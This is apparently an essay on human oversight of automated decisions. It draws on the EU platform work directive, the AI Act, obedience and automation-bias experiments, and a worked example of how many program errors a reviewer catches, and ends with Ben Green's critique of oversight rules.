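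Only four of the 27 EU member states wrote these rules into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, while Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted the same countries except Lithuania. They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

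Employees generally cannot sue a private company under a directive that their country has not yet put into law, so in most of the EU, overseers at these platforms still depend on whatever protection national law already gave them. Neither the directive nor the AI Act would have helped at naviHealth or Central Command. Both organisations are American, the directive covers only platforms, and the AI Act exempts military systems.

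### Matching the design to the motive

A right to override a program is most useful to someone who already wants to override it. Whether the clerk wants to override the program, and what stops her, depends on why she follows it.

If a clerk feels like an instrument of the department, the office should make the decision feel like her own. It could put her name on the letter to the family and show her what the payment is for, such as rent. In Milgram's experiments, people obeyed less when the victim was closer to them. A photograph of the family might make them feel closer to the clerk, but it might also bring out her prejudices, so facts about the consequences are probably safer.

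The evidence for personal responsibility is less clear. In the second beetle experiment, far fewer participants killed the beetles when the experimenter added that the decision was theirs. But those who complied after this reminder felt no more responsible than those who complied without it, so the reminder may have worked by giving people permission to refuse. Putting a clerk's name on a letter doesn't give the clerk that permission. If the clerk has no time to check, the name mainly gives an angry family someone to blame, so the manager who set the quota should sign too.

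A clerk who believes in the campaign against fraud already regards the decision as hers, so the office has to change what counts as loyalty. If its mission is to pay the right people the right amount, a clerk who helps a wrongly flagged family serves that mission just as much as one who catches fraud, and managers can record both as successes. Regular contact with claimants could also help her identify with them. Under the directive, workers' representatives take part in a review of automated decisions at least every two years, which is a modest version of this idea.

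Experiments give this approach only limited support. Le and Caspar found no link between identification with the experimenter and refusal, and they did not try to change what people identified with. But Milgram's volunteers refused far more often after two other teachers had refused, so telling staff about colleagues whose overrides proved right may do more than a new mission statement. The approach also carries a risk, because a clerk who identifies strongly with claimants may overlook real fraud.

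A clerk who dreads an argument needs a way to stop a decision without talking to anyone, such as a button that puts the payment decision on hold and sends the file to another team. The stop button in Article 14 is meant to bring the system to a safe halt, and whoever presses it may still have to face an annoyed supervisor. In Milgram's laboratory, obedience fell by about two thirds when the experimenter left the room and could be reached only by telephone. But a private way to stop helps only people who want to stop. In three of the four online studies by Birney and colleagues, most participants labelled every photograph even though they could have quit with a click.

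Managers can also discourage staff from disagreeing with a program by questioning only those who do. At naviHealth, staff had to defend only their requests for more days of care. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the EU's data protection supervisor, notes that operators may fear the consequences of an override if the system later turns out to be right. A supervisor could reduce this fear by picking files at random and asking clerks to justify their agreement as often as their disagreement.

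### Judging before seeing the answer

These measures would do little for a clerk who trusts the program, because she does not want to refuse its instructions. The usual advice is to have her record her own judgement before she sees the program's, and to tell her how often the program is wrong.

Recording a judgement first does not stop people from deferring to an AI system. In the simulated drone strikes, participants answered first but changed about six in ten answers after the robot disagreed. Tossell and colleagues also had cadets choose first, and about half changed their choice after the first piece of advice. Many moved only part of the way towards the assistant's recommendation of option 5, and the median choice went from 2 to 3 on the five-point scale.

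Neither experiment compared its participants with people who saw the advice immediately, so making a judgement before seeing the advice may still reduce how often people defer to it. It also leaves a record, without which a manager cannot tell whether a clerk agreed with the program all along or abandoned a correct answer.

Tossell and colleagues recommend that designers present competing values at the same time. Their results support this, since nearly all the cadets who had changed their choice changed it again when the assistant argued for the other side. People who see both arguments together are less likely to be swayed by which one came last.

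*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested a related measure, a period of practice without AI. Participants judged whether pictures of invented tissue samples had more dark or light cells, which supposedly showed whether a patient had a disease. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on most types of sample but was always wrong about one type. In the third experiment, 99 people sorted 40 samples alone and then 40 with the AI, while 98 others did the reverse.

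| Group | Errors on the critical samples, first phase | Errors on the critical samples, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Alone first, then with AI | 7% | 37% |
| With AI first, then alone | 37% | 33% |

Practising alone first gave people no visible protection, as they made just as many errors with the AI as people who had started with it. Noticing that the AI could be wrong was not enough either, since 81 percent of participants said afterwards that they had detected mistakes in its advice. This casts doubt on whether Article 14's awareness requirement would work, although noticing a machine's mistakes is not quite the same as being aware of one's own tendency to follow it.

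The group that started with the AI kept making the AI's mistake after the researchers switched it off. In the second experiment, their error rate fell from 35 to 18 percent once the AI was gone, but the rate among people who had never used it was only 5 percent. A clerk who has worked with a program for a year may therefore have absorbed some of its errors, so her first judgement may not be fully independent.

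Experts have more knowledge to draw on than these participants, who were online volunteers judging coloured cells, but that may not be enough. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

A general error rate does little to help a reviewer judge a particular case. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the AI was right about 50 of 60 samples, and all ten mistakes concerned the same type. A reviewer who knew which type it got wrong could have checked those ten samples and trusted the rest, while one who knew only that the AI was 83 percent accurate would not have known which advice to doubt. Offices should publish error rates for each kind of case, such as families with irregular income.

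The EDPS recommends that systems display a confidence score with each output, and that a welfare program refer unclear files to a person, for example when income records conflict. Both measures depend on accurate confidence scores. The experimental Air Force targeting system would have referred very few of its mistakes to a person, because its confidence scores were far higher than its accuracy.

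### Fifty errors in a thousand files

An invented example shows where errors get past a reviewer. Suppose a program decides 1,000 files and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer judges each file before she sees the program's answer, and she is right about 35 of those 50. She therefore disagrees with the program on these 35, but she gives way in 60 percent of disagreements. The number of errors she catches is

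50 × 0.70 × (1 − 0.60) = 14

or 28 percent. The other 36 get through, 15 because she made the same mistake as the program and 21 because she gave up a correct answer.

The reviewer will also sometimes be wrong when the program is right. Suppose she wrongly disagrees with it in 40 of the 950 files it decided correctly, and defers to it at the same rate as before. She then overrides 16 correct decisions. Together with the 36 program errors she left uncorrected, that makes 52 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if the office had used the program alone.

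| Situation | Program's errors caught | Correct decisions overridden | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviewer as described | 14 | 16 | 52 |
| Her first judgement misses half as many errors | 17 | 16 | 49 |
| She gives way half as often | 24.5 | 28 | 53.5 |
| The program makes half as many errors | 7 | 16 | 34 |
| She gives way in 20% of disagreements when she is right and 80% when she is wrong | 28 | 8 | 30 |

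If the only goal is to catch errors, getting the reviewer to give way half as often helps much more than improving her first judgement. Even if she judged all 50 files correctly, she would catch only 20 errors if she still gave way in 60 percent of disagreements. But a reviewer who only becomes more stubborn also overrides more correct decisions, and in this example the total number of errors rises slightly. An office might accept that increase if the errors she catches are wrongly stopped payments and the ones she adds are small overpayments.

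The biggest improvement comes from helping her tell when she is right and the program is wrong. That takes time and evidence, but only for the 75 files (35 + 40) on which they disagree. Spending another ten minutes on each of these would take 12.5 hours, compared with about 167 hours for all 1,000. This is a practical reason to record her judgement first, because otherwise nobody would know which 75 files to look at again. Reviewing only those files would miss the 15 errors that she and the program share, so the office also needs to check some files on which they agree.

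The same arithmetic applies to the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match. If each reviewer independently caught 28 percent of the errors, the pair would catch 48 percent (1 − 0.72²). In practice they would probably catch fewer, since both see the same recommendation and each may assume the other has checked it carefully.

### Can oversight make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies also make faulty or controversial programs look legitimate, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing out that a human makes the final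 decision. Responsibility then shifts from the officials who chose the program to the staff who use it.

This criticism applies to the reviewer in the example. With her review, the office makes two more wrong decisions than the program alone would have made, yet it could truthfully say that a trained person had reviewed every file.

Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that any planned oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the justification and evidence before the agency adopts the program.

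Weak oversight could be defended on the grounds that the alternative may be no oversight. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber 825 million euros for firing drivers through automated systems. In a survey of Texas platform workers cited by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. If the workers' reports are accurate, many of these mistakes could be found once somebody looked. But the workers were cleared only after losing access to their accounts, and people who examine a complaint have more information than someone who approves hundreds of decisions a day.

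Another reply is that better design can fix the problems Green found. The EDPS agrees that adding a human does not ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability, but it thinks carefully structured oversight can work. It also suggests that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations should treat the system as if it were making the decisions. This would remove much of the false reassurance that worries Green, because the organisation could no longer describe the system as merely advisory.

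Better training or a better screen does not help when overseers have too little power. The EDPS gives the example of the British exam regulator Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Involving a person can also have benefits beyond catching errors. Someone who loses an income may want an explanation and a chance to tell their side, and the directive's contact person provides both. This is a good argument for a right to be heard, but it does not justify using a program that makes too many mistakes.

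Green's strongest point is that an agency that counts on its reviewers to make a program safe should have to show that they can. The agency can test this fairly cheaply by planting files with known errors among the ordinary work, counting how many the reviewers catch, and correcting any they miss before anyone loses money. If reviewers caught 28 percent of the errors, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 12 percentage points with 50 planted errors and about six with 200. The agency would also have to count how many correct decisions the reviewers overrode, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.
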